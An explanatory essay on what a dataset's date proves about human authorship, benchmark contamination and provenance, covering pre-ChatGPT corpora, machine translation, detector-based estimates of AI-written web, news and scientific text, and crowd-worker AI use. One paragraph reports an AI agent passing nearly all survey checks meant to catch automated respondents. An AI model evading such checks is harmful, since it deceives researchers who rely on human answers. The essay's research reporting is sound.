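# What a dataset's date can certify: human authorship, unseen tests and provenance

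## What can a date tell us about a dataset?

Researchers often treat a dataset's date as evidence about its contents. They take text from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, as a sample of human writing. They also take exam questions published last month as a fair test of a model whose training ended last year. People speak of "pre-cutoff" data in both settings, but the cutoff for the writing sample is the release of ChatGPT, while the cutoff for the exam is the end of one model's training.

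ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that learns to write by predicting the next piece of text in a large body of writing. This training data comes largely from the public web. Developers usually announce a training cutoff, the date after which they say nothing was added to the training data. Researchers measure how good a model is with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Benchmark contamination occurs when the questions, the answers or close variants of them were in the training data. The model may then be repeating memorized answers, so its score is poor evidence of how it would do on new questions.

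### Two inferences

To infer authorship, we need an item's latest possible date, meaning a date by which it must already have existed (historians call this a *terminus ante quem*). If the item existed by date L, and nobody had a certain capability until a later date C, then nobody used that capability to make the item.

To infer from an item's date that a model has not seen it, we need a date before which the item cannot have existed (a *terminus post quem*). If the item did not exist before date E, nothing entered the model's training data after date K, and E is later than K, then the model did not train on the item.

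The foundation that hosts Wikipedia regularly releases "dumps", files that hold the text of every article at the time. The August 2022 dump is about three months older than ChatGPT, so ChatGPT wrote none of it. But a model with a 2024 training cutoff may have trained on the dump, so a quiz drawn from it would be a bad benchmark for that model. Parts of the same dump are safe for testing a model whose training data ended in 2019. For example, the article on the January 2022 volcanic eruption in Tonga was written after the eruption, so that model cannot have seen it.

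Inferring an earliest possible date from an event, as in that last step, is the easy kind of dating. Starling Lab's *Time for Trusted Timestamping* (2024), a guide from a research group at Stanford, illustrates it with kidnappers who photograph a hostage holding that day's newspaper. The photograph can't be older than the newspaper, because nobody could have known the headlines sooner. The authorship inference depends on proving that something existed *before* a certain time, which is harder because anyone can put old news into a new document.

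Neither inference works in reverse, so a date can rule out an origin but not establish one. A person may well have written a page from 2024, and a model with a 2024 cutoff may never have trained on a given page from 2022.

### What has to be true

The inference about authorship holds only if the date is true. The Wikipedia dump carries its date in its file name, and anyone can rename a file. Starling Lab distinguishes writing a time into a file's metadata, which takes one line of code, from proving that the time is correct. A date can be wrong by accident, because of careless metadata, or on purpose, because someone backdated the item by giving it a date earlier than its real one. One defence is a cryptographic timestamp, which uses a short fingerprint of a file to prove that the file existed by a certain time. The dump is fairly safe even without one, since many people downloaded it in 2022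 and could compare their copies, but a photograph from one private phone has no other copies to compare it with.

The copy in hand must also be unchanged since that date. A dump is a snapshot fixed at a known time, but the live encyclopedia keeps changing, and half the sentences in an article begun in 2005 may come from edits made in 2024. A re-uploaded dump may also have been altered. If somebody runs the August 2022 dump through a translation program in 2025 and posts the result under the old name, the text dates from 2025 despite its name. Temporal leakage is the general term for later information that gets into a corpus, a search result or a model that is supposed to stop at an earlier date.

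Finally, it must be true that nobody who could have made the item had the capability at the time. The choice of C matters here because a laboratory has a model for some months before the public does, so a text by the laboratory's own staff needs an earlier cutoff than a text by a stranger. The claim must also specify the capability. An August 2022 date rules out ChatGPT as the author, but not every machine, because programs were already writing some of the web's text before 2022.

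We can infer from a dataset's date that a model has not seen its questions only if three conditions hold. First, the questions must be no older than their claimed earliest date. Publication dates are a weak guide to this, since a benchmark published in 2026 may consist of questions from a 2015 textbook. Second, the questions must be new in substance as well as wording, because a model that trained on the 2015 version has a head start on a paraphrase. Third, the training data must contain nothing from after the stated cutoff. Developers can be wrong about this, or can add later material in a further round of training, and the model then behaves as if it had a different cutoff, called its effective cutoff. Researchers can look for signs of contamination with a temporal split, which compares the model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. Even if they find none, they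 still don't know how the model would do with a search engine, because it could then look up answers that it never trained on.

Which inference a wrong date threatens depends on the direction of the error. If an item is newer than its label, the authorship inference can fail, while the unseen-data inference only becomes safer. If an item is older than its label, the unseen-data inference can fail, and the authorship inference becomes safer. Researchers who collect human writing should therefore worry about new text with old dates, while those who build benchmarks should worry about old text with new dates.

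### Three meanings of "ground truth"

People sometimes call old data "ground truth", which can mean that a person wrote the text, that an answer is correct (as in a benchmark's answer key), or that a record is authentic (e.g., a photograph shows something that really happened in front of a camera). A date supports these three claims to very different degrees.

A date is direct evidence only about who wrote the text, and only because it can rule out some authors. The August 2022 date rules out ChatGPT, but not people or older programs. Inferring that a person wrote the text is usually reasonable for an encyclopedia article of several thousand words, but less so for a two-line stub about an asteroid.

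The date provides almost no evidence that a dataset's contents are correct. The dump preserves every mistake and hoax that Wikipedia's volunteers had not yet caught. It also gives Elizabeth II as the reigning British monarch, which was correct until 8 September 2022. The date helps a reader choose which moment to check that statement against, but somebody still has to check it.

A date can only partly establish authenticity. Starling Lab lists "proof of technology" among the reasons to timestamp a file, since an owner who can show that a picture is older than the AI software can answer the charge that the software made it. The guide's author expects such proof to bring back the older argument over whether a picture looks "PhotoShopped". This seems right, because a proved date of 2015 rules out an image generator from 2023 but not retouching, staged scenes or a false caption, all of which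 were possible in 2015.

### Steel from before the bomb

Pre-2022 text is usually compared to "low-background" steel, which was made before the first nuclear explosions in 1945. Those explosions and later ones released radioactive isotopes into the atmosphere. Steelmakers blow air, or oxygen taken from air, through molten iron, so traces of the isotopes, including cobalt-60, ended up in new steel. Even tiny amounts in an instrument's housing can interfere with measurements of faint radiation, so instrument builders used the older steel. Much of it came from scrapped or sunken ships, including the German warships scuttled at Scapa Flow after the First World War.

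Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, people online were applying the term "low-background steel" to text. In March 2023 John Graham-Cumming, then chief technology officer of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, registered the domain lowbackgroundsteel.ai and began to list data sources that predate the AI boom, according to *The launch of ChatGPT polluted the world forever*, a June 2025 article in The Register. They include the Arctic Code Vault, a February 2020 snapshot of the software on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the August 2022 Wikipedia dump. The worry behind such lists, according to the article, is that developers now train models on synthetic data, i.e., the output of other models, and that successive generations may degrade as a result, which researchers call model collapse. In the title of his June 2025 post *Low-background Steel*, Graham-Cumming calls what the catalogue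 offers "content without AI contamination". How well that description fits the Wikipedia dump depends on the premises above.

Robyn Speer decided to stop collecting new data for wordfreq, a software library that gives the frequency of words in many languages. Linguists use it to study how usage changes. Speer describes its data as a snapshot of language through about 2021 and thinks a further update is unlikely. The first reason given in *Why wordfreq will not be updated* is contamination. Speer doubts that anyone has "reliable information" about how people have used language since 2021. Part of wordfreq's data came from the open web, where machine-written pages would now distort the counts. Speer's example is "delve", which ChatGPT used so often that the word's overall frequency rose about tenfold, according to an analysis by Philip Shapira that Speer cites.

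Speer had two objections besides contamination. X and Reddit had closed off or started charging for data that used to be free, and Speer did not want to do work that could benefit generative AI or that people might confuse with it. The end of wordfreq is therefore weaker evidence of ruined data than it may look, because clean text alone would not have resolved these two objections. Slashdot quotes Speer as saying that wordfreq's sources had always contained spam, but that it was "manageable".

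The two projects also use different cutoff dates. Graham-Cumming's catalogue includes the August 2022 dump, but the dump falls outside the period for which Speer trusts the record of human usage. The right cutoff depends on which capability one wants to exclude and how much machine text a given use can tolerate. A few thousand machine-written sentences would matter little in a count of common words but a great deal in a study of rare ones.

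### Where the comparison fails

Lab News' *Lab Babble*, a column in a British laboratory magazine, makes the boldest version of the comparison, that 2022 is to the digital world what 1945 was to the radiological one. But the steel problem has largely gone away, while machine-written text does not decay. At its peak in the early 1960s, weapons testing added about 0.11 millisieverts a year to a natural background of 2.4. The excess fell after the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, and by 2008 it was 0.005. Hackaday's *Low Background Steel* points out that cobalt-60 has a half-life of 5.26 years, so by 2026 only about 0.002% of any cobalt-60 from 1945 is left. Most instruments now work well with new steel, and only the most sensitive need anything older. A paragraph that a chatbot wrote in 2023, by contrast, will still be machine-written in 2050, and people will have copied it by then.

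The comparison is too optimistic in that respect, but too pessimistic about supply. The essay *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media’s Most Valuable Asset* (2025) argues that publishers' archives are precious because they record a period nobody can recreate. That is true of the period, but people still produce human writing. For *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026), Pew Research Center ran 490,000 English-language web pages from the archive Common Crawl through an AI detector. Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* (2026) says that about 10% of the pages sampled in July 2026 showed signs of AI authorship, as did 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's launch. The Next Web (2026) explains that the overall figure is lower because most of the web predates the models. The 35% is the relevant figure for the supply of new human text, and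 it means that nearly two thirds of recent pages showed no such signs. Even if the detector had missed as many AI-written pages as it caught, three recent pages in ten would still be free of AI writing.

New human text is also worth having because old text, though written by humans, lacks recent knowledge and vocabulary. The August 2022 dump, for example, contains nothing about the four years since. Steel does not have this problem, because a plate from 1910 shields a detector as well as one from last year.

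The comparison does hold for later contamination. Old steel can pick up radioactivity long after its manufacture, for instance from welding rods that contain thorium, and an old text can pick up machine-written sentences from a later edit. But a physicist can check a steel plate with a radiation counter, and no tool detects machine-written text as reliably. Pew Research Center warns that detectors sometimes flag documents that people wrote and pass documents that AI wrote. Even a detector with a low false positive rate, meaning that it wrongly flags a small share of human-written texts, will mislabel many texts in a large archive. These errors matter less in an estimate for half a million pages than in a judgment about one. For a single page, a well-supported date from before AI could write such text is usually better evidence of who wrote it than anything a detector finds in the wording.

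## What does "written before ChatGPT" rule out?

No single date marks when AI became able to write like a person. The usual choice is 30 November 2022, because ChatGPT's release that day let anyone with a browser generate a page of text for free (OpenAI, 2022). But outsiders had already been using OpenAI's earlier models to write fluent paragraphs for more than three years.

### The candidate dates

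OpenAI released GPT-2, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, in stages during 2019. The smallest version came out in February and larger ones in May and August, while OpenAI studied how people might misuse the largest. By August, people could try the model on a public website, and more than five other groups had built their own copies. The full version followed on 5 November, according to ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019). When researchers at Cornell showed people GPT-2 news articles that a person had picked from the model's output, 72% of one group found them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Text from before February 2019 is therefore older than any public version of GPT-2, but text from 2020 could include its output, though probably very little does.

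OpenAI next gave selected customers access to GPT-3 on 11 June 2020 through an API, which let their programs send text to the model and receive text back (OpenAI, 2020). *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (OpenAI, 2021) reports that by March 2021 more than 300 applications were using the model and it was producing 4.5 billion words a day. At that rate it would take about five weeks to match the whole of C4, a well-known training corpus of 156 billion words and punctuation marks. Many of GPT-3's words were search answers, summaries or game dialogue that probably never reached the public web, so the figure is a poor guide to how much of the web GPT-3 wrote, but it does show that heavy use began at least 20 months before ChatGPT.

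On 18 November 2021 OpenAI (2021) dropped the GPT-3 waiting list, but only for developers in supported countries. AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021) lists Cuba, Iran and Russia among the countries left out. A text from one of these countries is less likely to have been generated by GPT-3 than an American text from the same month, although someone abroad could have sent GPT-3's output there.

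Code, pictures and speech need different cutoff dates. A code-completion tool based on GPT-2 appeared in the summer of 2019, and GitHub Copilot, which suggests whole blocks of code, was in use by November 2021, as *OpenAI Ends GPT-3 API Waitlist* (2021) notes. The Arctic Code Vault's snapshot of February 2020 therefore predates Copilot but not AI-assisted programming. For pictures, ChatGPT's release is too late a cutoff. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) describes a preview of its image generator in April 2022 and open sign-up that September, when 1.5 million users were making more than two million images a day. A picture from October 2022 predates ChatGPT but may have been made with DALL·E. For speech, the cutoff depends on whether one wants to exclude the technique or its cheap public use. DeepMind presented WaveNet, a neural network that generates speech, in 2016,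 but ElevenLabs opened its voice-cloning service to the public only in January 2023.

The kind of machine-generated text likely to appear in a pre-ChatGPT dataset also depends on the language. OpenAI offered the GPT-3 API in 2020 for "virtually any English language task". In many other languages, machine translation, which has been free online since late 1997, had already filled web pages by then.

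### Machine-made text from before GPT-3

In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) studied 32 Common Crawl snapshots taken between December 2017 and February 2020. They grouped each sentence with its translations, such as "hello" with the Spanish "hola" and the Portuguese "olá", which gave 6.4 billion distinct sentences in 90 languages. About 9.4% of the English sentences and 17.5% of the French sentences in the crawls had a translation somewhere on the web.

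Those shares may include original sentences and human translations as well as machine translations. To find out whether people or software had done the translating, the researchers used a program to grade the quality of the translations. Sentences in only two languages averaged 74.5, and those in eight or more averaged 68.3. Human translators have no obvious reason to do worse work on texts that appear in many languages, whereas a site owner who wants eight languages cheaply will use software. This suggests that much of the text that appears in many languages is machine-translated, but the inference rests on quality scores, not on records of how the pages were made. The paper also reports that 57.1% of sentences with a translation, not of all sentences on the web, appear in three or more languages.

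The effect is far stronger in small languages than in English. A translated sentence appeared in 4.0 languages on average in the ten best-represented languages, and in 8.6 in the ten least represented. When the researchers traced 100 of the widely translated English sentences, most came from low-effort articles, such as tips for new boat owners. Nothing suggested that these had been translated into English, so the English versions look like originals, and software probably produced the others. Thompson and colleagues conclude that a large fraction of the web in lower-resource languages is machine-translated, though they lacked the totals to calculate a share for the 36 smallest of their 90 languages. A date from before ChatGPT is therefore much better evidence of a human author for a page in English than for a page in a language with few websites of its own.

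English corpora contain machine translation as well. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a web crawl from April 2019 that was filtered to keep only natural English. The website contributing the most text is Google Patents, which uses software to translate foreign patents. More than 10% of the roughly 90,700 patents in the corpus come from offices that require filings in another language, such as Japanese or Chinese. Some of those offices also accept a translation from the applicant, so the share of machine translations is lower. For some older patents, one program read the scanned page, with the misspellings and missing words typical of such software, and another translated the result.

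Wikipedia has had bots, programs that edit automatically, since 2002. The bot that has created the most articles is Lsjbot, which Sverker Johansson wrote to turn data about species and places into short standard entries, without using a language model. By 2014 it had created 2.7 million articles. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, is now the second-largest Wikipedia, with 6.1 million articles and 245 active users. Programs, mainly Lsjbot, started nearly all of those articles, and by 2020 Lsjbot was doing only maintenance there. A Cebuano dump from August 2022 would predate ChatGPT, as the English dump in Graham-Cumming's catalogue does, but almost none of its articles would have been started by a person.

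News organizations also use templates. In 2014 the Associated Press began publishing company earnings reports that software wrote from financial data, and it soon published about ten times as many as its reporters had. That same year, Quakebot, a Los Angeles Times program, was turning US Geological Survey alerts into short earthquake reports. The newspaper's website is one of the 25 largest sources in C4, although Quakebot's reports can make up only a tiny part of the site's text there.

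Some scientific papers published before ChatGPT contain text produced by nonsense generators or paraphrasing software. SCIgen, a nonsense generator, drops random technical terms into ready-made sentences. *Algorithmic Detection of Computer Generated Text* (2010) recounts that a SCIgen paper got into a conference in 2005. Such papers are rare, at an estimated 4.29 per million. Paraphrasing software has left more traces. In *Tortured phrases* (2021), Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov collected expressions that no specialist would use, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence and "flag to clamor" for signal to noise. They suspect that authors ran text through tools that translate it or swap words for synonyms. CNRS News, the magazine of the French national research centre, reports 416 papers with at least two such phrases from 2018, 638 from 2019, 1,135 from 2020 and more than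 1,500 from 2021. The 2021 figure is only about one paper in 4,000, though the screening finds only phrases already on its list. The 2018 papers are older than GPT-2, so neither it nor any later model can have written them.

An early date therefore excludes only the output of particular programs. Even a 1996 cutoff would let in text from commercial translation systems, which have been on sale since the 1970s. Much of this older machine text is easy to find. Google Patents text all comes from a single web domain, and if a bot created a Wikipedia article, the edit history lists the bot.

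### Choosing a cutoff

Use of language models grew gradually between 2019 and 2022, so an earlier cutoff gives purer text but less of it. A cutoff of February 2019 loses almost four years of writing compared with one of November 2022, including everything about Covid-19. How much the added purity matters depends on whether the user pools the data. Suppose a corpus covers 100 months of equal size, and machines wrote 5% of the last month and nothing before it. Machines then wrote 0.05% of the whole corpus, which would noticeably change very few pooled counts. But if a researcher plots the same corpus month by month, the final point is 5% machine-written, and that is where a new trend would appear.

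If a single machine-written item would seriously damage the result, the cutoff date should fall before the first public version of any model that could have produced it. If a small share of machine-written text is harmless, a later date is better because it keeps more text. Either way, the user still has to remove older machine text by its source, because no practical cutoff date excludes it.

For a study of common English words, a cutoff of November 2022 is good enough. *Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing* (2025) compares the abstracts of 905,057 research preprints from before and after ChatGPT, leaving out December 2022 on the grounds that people need time to adopt a new tool. Its "before" period includes a year in which developers in supported countries could use GPT-3 without joining a waitlist, but a few early users would only make the measured change slightly too small.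 For rare words, Speer's cutoff of about 2021 is easier to defend. In Cebuano, no cutoff after Lsjbot's main work would help, because the words in the bot's stock sentences, repeated millions of times, would top the frequency list unless someone removed its articles.

Tests of AI detectors need much purer data. Researchers measure a detector's false positive rate by running it on texts they believe are human, so any machine-written text it catches is wrongly counted as a false positive. If a model wrote five of 1,000 supposedly human texts, and the detector flags those five along with five human ones, its measured false positive rate is 1%, about double the real rate. Using texts from before February 2019 avoids contamination by GPT-2 and its successors.

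Machine translation can cause a detector to flag human writing as synthetic. Cabanac and colleagues ran a GPT-2 detector on 50 abstracts from well-regarded mathematics journals, and none scored 0.9 or more on a scale where 1 means almost certainly synthetic. After Google Translate turned the same abstracts into Chinese and back, 20% scored that high. So did 36% of 50 Chinese abstracts that they translated into English with the same software. A text's date doesn't settle whether a machine-translated human text counts as human, so whoever builds the test set must decide that beforehand.

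For a training corpus, volume usually matters more than keeping out the occasional machine-written page, so a cutoff in late 2022 makes more sense than one in 2019. Filtering by source then removes most of the machine-written text. Thompson and colleagues suggest using the number of languages in which a sentence appears as a sign of machine translation. In small languages, filtering on that number would probably clean a corpus more than moving the cutoff back several years.

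### Old data can still be wrong or lopsided

A date before ChatGPT doesn't make a dataset reliable in other ways, though people sometimes treat it as if it does. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio, all older than ChatGPT. A program flagged items whose labels looked unlikely. Five paid workers then examined each flagged item, except in the two largest sets, where only a sample was examined. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

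On average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The true figure may be higher, because nobody checked the items that the program had passed. In the validation set of ImageNet, the collection of photographs that researchers long used to rank image-recognition systems, 2,916 of 50,000 labels failed the check. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, had only 15 errors in 10,000, while in QuickDraw, a collection of doodles, the estimate was about 10%. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet. But larger models were more likely to reproduce the labelling mistakes, and the researchers calculated that a 6% rise in the prevalence of mislabelled items would let a small model overtake a larger one on the corrected labels.

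Old data can also be a poor sample of the people it is meant to represent. C4's makers discarded every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. Dodge and colleagues used a program to sort the pages by dialect and found that the filter had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 6.2% of those in the English typical of white Americans. Many of the discarded pages were about medicine, law or politics. In a sample of the remaining pages, 51.3% were on servers in the United States, and India had 3.4% as many as the United States. Server location is a rough guide to where authors live, but hosting alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Removing the machine-translated patents would increase C4's share of human writing but would not correct either imbalance.

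## How is older text used as a baseline for human writing?

People wrote nearly all text from before ChatGPT, so researchers use it to measure an AI detector's false positive rate. They can then correct the detector's count on new texts. Older text is also the baseline for studies that count words instead of using a detector, and for studies of whether paid workers and survey respondents still write their own answers.

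### Correcting a detector's count

A researcher first collects old texts that resemble the new ones and runs the detector on them. The share it flags is the false positive rate. The researcher then runs the detector, with the same settings, on the new texts. To correct the share flagged there for the detector's errors, the researcher also needs the detection rate, which is the share of AI-written texts that the detector catches. Old texts can't supply this rate because almost none of them are AI-written, so researchers usually measure it on texts they generated with a model.

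The flags on the new texts are a mixture of AI-written texts that the detector caught and human texts that it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = share × detection rate + (1 − share) × false positive rate

The unknown here is the share of new texts that AI wrote. Solving for it gives

share = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

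Suppose a detector flags 8% of new texts and 1% of old ones, and catches 80% of AI-written texts. If it still wrongly flags 1% of human texts, the AI-written share of new texts is 7/79, or about 8.9%. But if people's writing has changed since 2022 and the detector now wrongly flags 3% of human texts, the share is only 5/77, or about 6.5%. The old texts can't be used to detect this change because they were written before it.

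Such drift matters less as AI writing becomes more common. If the detector flagged 35% of new texts, the same drift would lower the estimate only from 43.0% to 41.6%. An error in the detection rate would then matter more, since a rate of 60% instead of 80% would raise the estimate from 43.0% to 57.6%.

The correction works for collections but not for single texts. In the first version of the example, about one in nine flagged texts has a human author, and the formula doesn't identify which ones. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and a false positive rate can't show whether that is true.

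In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) used a simple form of the method. They took 2,965 English articles from before March 2022 and set two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, to flag about 1% of them. GPTZero then flagged 5.36% of 2,909 articles created in August 2024. Subtracting the 1% left 4.36%, which is a lower bound because they did not correct for AI-written articles that the detector missed. If the detector caught 80% of AI-written articles, the full formula would give about 5.5%.

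The overlap between the two detectors is good evidence that most of their shared flags were correct. They flagged 45 of the same new articles, compared with about five expected by chance, and they never wrongly flagged the same old article.

### Estimates for the web and the press

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) published the newest estimate for the whole web in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and used the 30 snapshots from before January 2022 as the baseline. By August 2026, they estimate, about 24% of pages with at least 500 characters of text contained AI-generated or AI-edited writing. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 in the two years before. It was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on .edu and .gov sites.

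The baseline should consist of the same kind of text as the new material, because a detector's false positive rate varies with the kind of text. One team set its main detector, Open Pangram, to flag 1% of the human texts in a benchmark. It flagged 4.5% of old English web pages and 28.5% of old pages that mixed English with another language. The mistakes clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates caused many of them. The team therefore estimated false positive rates separately by language, page length and type of site.

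Open Pangram's flags on the old pages were probably mistakes, although machine text was on the web well before 2022. Visokay and colleagues ran a newer commercial detector from the same company on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. The check is weaker evidence about older kinds of machine text, such as machine translation, which the baseline counts as human.

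Pew Research Center's figure of 10% for English pages in July 2026 is much lower than the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues give for English-only pages a month later, although both teams used Open Pangram. Pew did not correct for the detector's errors, but this explains little of the gap. According to Pew's methodology, the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. With a detection rate of 73%, roughly Open Pangram's rate on unfamiliar benchmarks, the formula raises Pew's 10% only to about 13%.

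More likely, the two teams were counting different things. The same detector flagged over four times as many old English pages in one study as in the other, so either its settings or the text it received must have differed. Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with little or no usable text, which made up 42% of the total, and found AI writing about twice as common on long pages as on short ones. Pew's methodology doesn't mention a minimum length. Until someone runs both procedures on the same pages, a reasonable estimate for the share of English pages with AI writing could be anywhere from a tenth to a third.

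Visokay and colleagues give a range of 22.9% to 24.4% for their overall figure, which looks too narrow. On web pages, the denominator of the formula, detection rate minus false positive rate, was close to zero for their second detector, Binoculars, so the English estimate rests almost entirely on Open Pangram. In their model, Open Pangram's denominator is 0.97 for some English pages, which is possible only if it catches at least 97% of AI writing. It caught 73% on benchmarks. If it does no better on the web, the true share is considerably higher than they estimate.

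Estimates are higher for newly published pages than for the web as a whole. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, found AI-generated or AI-assisted text on about 35% of new websites by mid-2025. Pew also reports 35% for pages dated after ChatGPT's launch, but only 10% to 15% of the pages in its samples carry a date, and those pages may not be typical.

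In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran a detector on 186,000 articles that 1,500 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It flagged about 9% as partly or fully AI-generated. Opinion pieces in the Washington Post, New York Times and Wall Street Journal were 6.4 times as likely to contain AI-generated text as those papers' news articles. The team also checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found that very few disclosed AI use, so counting disclosures would miss most of it.

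News sites also publish a lot of text from templates. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) counted an article as AI-generated only if at least two of three detectors flagged it, but some of the flagged items were still weather forecasts or subscription ads. An old baseline corrects for such items only if the outlets published as many of them before 2022 as they do now.

The web estimates rely on crawls that miss much of social media. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that AI wrote about 2.5% of 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024. More than a third of that period came before ChatGPT's release, so the rate was probably above 2.5% by July 2024.

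### Counting words

Researchers can also compare how often certain words appear in old and new texts. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) did this for 15.1 million abstracts in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. It used the share of abstracts containing each word in 2021 and 2022 to project the share for 2024, then compared that projection with the actual share. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The share containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, so at least 5.2% of abstracts had been processed with a language model, provided that nothing else had made the word more popular.

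Combining words raises this lower bound. A set of 291 fairly rare words gave 13.6%, and a separate set of ten common ones gave 13.4%, so the team concluded that authors had used language models on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts. The true share could be much higher, because many AI-edited abstracts contain none of these words.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, turned the lower bound into an estimate. The word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, 17 percentage points more than the 33% predicted from the 2018 to 2022 trend. Some AI-assisted abstracts would have contained the word anyway. Dividing the gap by 67%, the share of abstracts expected to lack the word, implies that at least 25% of abstracts were AI-assisted. This is the detector formula again, with "contains the word" as the flag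 and an assumed detection rate of 100%. No single word appears in every AI-assisted abstract, but almost all of them will contain at least one word from a long enough list.

By this method, 89% of full biomedical papers showed signs of AI assistance in December 2025, as did 68% of abstracts. The 89% includes any paper in which a model helped, even if it only polished a paragraph. Among 255-word passages, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI in 68% of those from discussion sections but only 32% of those from methods sections.

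The disadvantage of a long word list is a very high false positive rate. In 2022, 83% of papers contained at least one word from one of the team's lists. By 2025 this had risen to 95%, and after allowing for the earlier trend, the team estimated AI use at 68% for the year. If human authors had reached 90% without AI, the estimate would have been only 50%. The team tested its procedure on simulated papers and recovered the true share to within two percentage points. However, human vocabulary did not change in the simulation, so the test supports the arithmetic but not the assumption that the old trend continued.

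Liang and colleagues developed a third approach, which uses samples of both human and AI writing. They measured how often each word appears in human sentences from before ChatGPT and in sentences they had a model write. They then estimated α, the fraction of sentences in the new papers that is AI-generated. For a given α, the probability of seeing a sentence is (1 − α) times its probability in human writing plus α times its probability in AI writing. The estimate is the α that makes the observed sentences most probable. According to Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, the method's error in earlier tests was below 3.5%.

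*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes how the team applied the method to 1,121,912 scientific papers from January 2020 to September 2024. By the end of that period, the estimates were 23% for computer science abstracts and 9% for abstracts in the Nature family of journals. Liang and colleagues had earlier applied the method to peer reviews from several AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, and estimated that between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text was substantially AI-modified. Russo and colleagues (2025) instead used a detector and an old baseline, and estimated that reviewers had used AI for at least 15.8% of the reviews at one of these conferences, ICLR 2024.

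The mixture method depends heavily on the AI-written sample. Holzwarth and colleagues note that two teams studying computer science abstracts from early 2024 estimated the AI share at 18% and 35%, having used different prompts and models to produce their samples. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) avoids this problem by using real papers whose authors said they had used a model. It also fixes the share at zero for papers submitted before 2020. But authors who disclose AI use may use it more heavily than those who don't. If so, the method overstates how easy AI assistance is to detect, and the true share is higher than the title suggests.

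### Crowd workers and survey respondents

Researchers often pay people online to summarize texts, label data or answer surveys, and treat the results as human judgments. In 2023 Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West repeated an older summarization task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They trained a detector on summaries from before ChatGPT and on new ones that ChatGPT wrote, and recorded keystrokes to see who had pasted in text. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Only 44 workers took part, so the result is an early sign of the problem but doesn't show how common it is across the industry.

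In a follow-up study, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that around 30% of workers used a model when nobody told them not to. Asking them not to and disabling copy and paste cut this by about half. In a study by Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), 34% of people on an online research platform said they had used a language model to help them answer open-ended survey questions. The researchers also compared answers from three studies older than ChatGPT with answers that a model generated. The model's answers were more alike and more positive, especially about social groups, so a survey with many AI-written answers could make people seem to agree more than they do.

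Multiple-choice answers and labels are harder to check, because a worker who clicks "positive" or "negative" leaves no prose to analyse. Workers also have a reason to use AI for these tasks, since Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) found that ChatGPT labelled text more accurately than crowd workers did, for less than a third of a cent per label. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that an AI agent could take online surveys and pass 99.8% of the questions meant to catch inattentive or automated respondents. His experiment did not measure how often people use AI this way.

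Labels from before ChatGPT are also a useful baseline. A researcher can give an old task to new workers and see whether they agree with one another more than the original workers did. Greater agreement could be a sign that the new workers used AI, but clearer instructions would have the same effect. For measuring how closely a model matches human judgment, old labels are safer than new ones, because some of the new "human" labels may come from a model. Old labels still contain mistakes, as Northcutt and colleagues found.

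### What else has changed since 2022?

All of these methods assume that AI is the main reason new texts differ from old ones. Topics also change, so Kobak and colleagues checked for this by repeating their analysis for every year from 2013 to 2023. From 2013 to 2019, no word appeared in more than an extra 1% of abstracts. During the pandemic many did, and four words related to Covid-19 together appeared in an extra 6.9% of abstracts in 2021. Treating every unexpected word as a sign of AI would have wrongly suggested widespread use a year before ChatGPT. But almost all the pandemic words were about subject matter, while the new words of 2024 mostly reflected style, such as "crucial" and "notably". The team counted only the style words, so a change of topic is unlikely to explain its result.

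Old texts may also differ from new ones because people have had longer to edit them. Brooks and colleagues worried that this had made the older Wikipedia articles more polished. They found that articles with more edits scored slightly higher for AI, which would inflate the false positive rate and, if anything, make their estimate too low.

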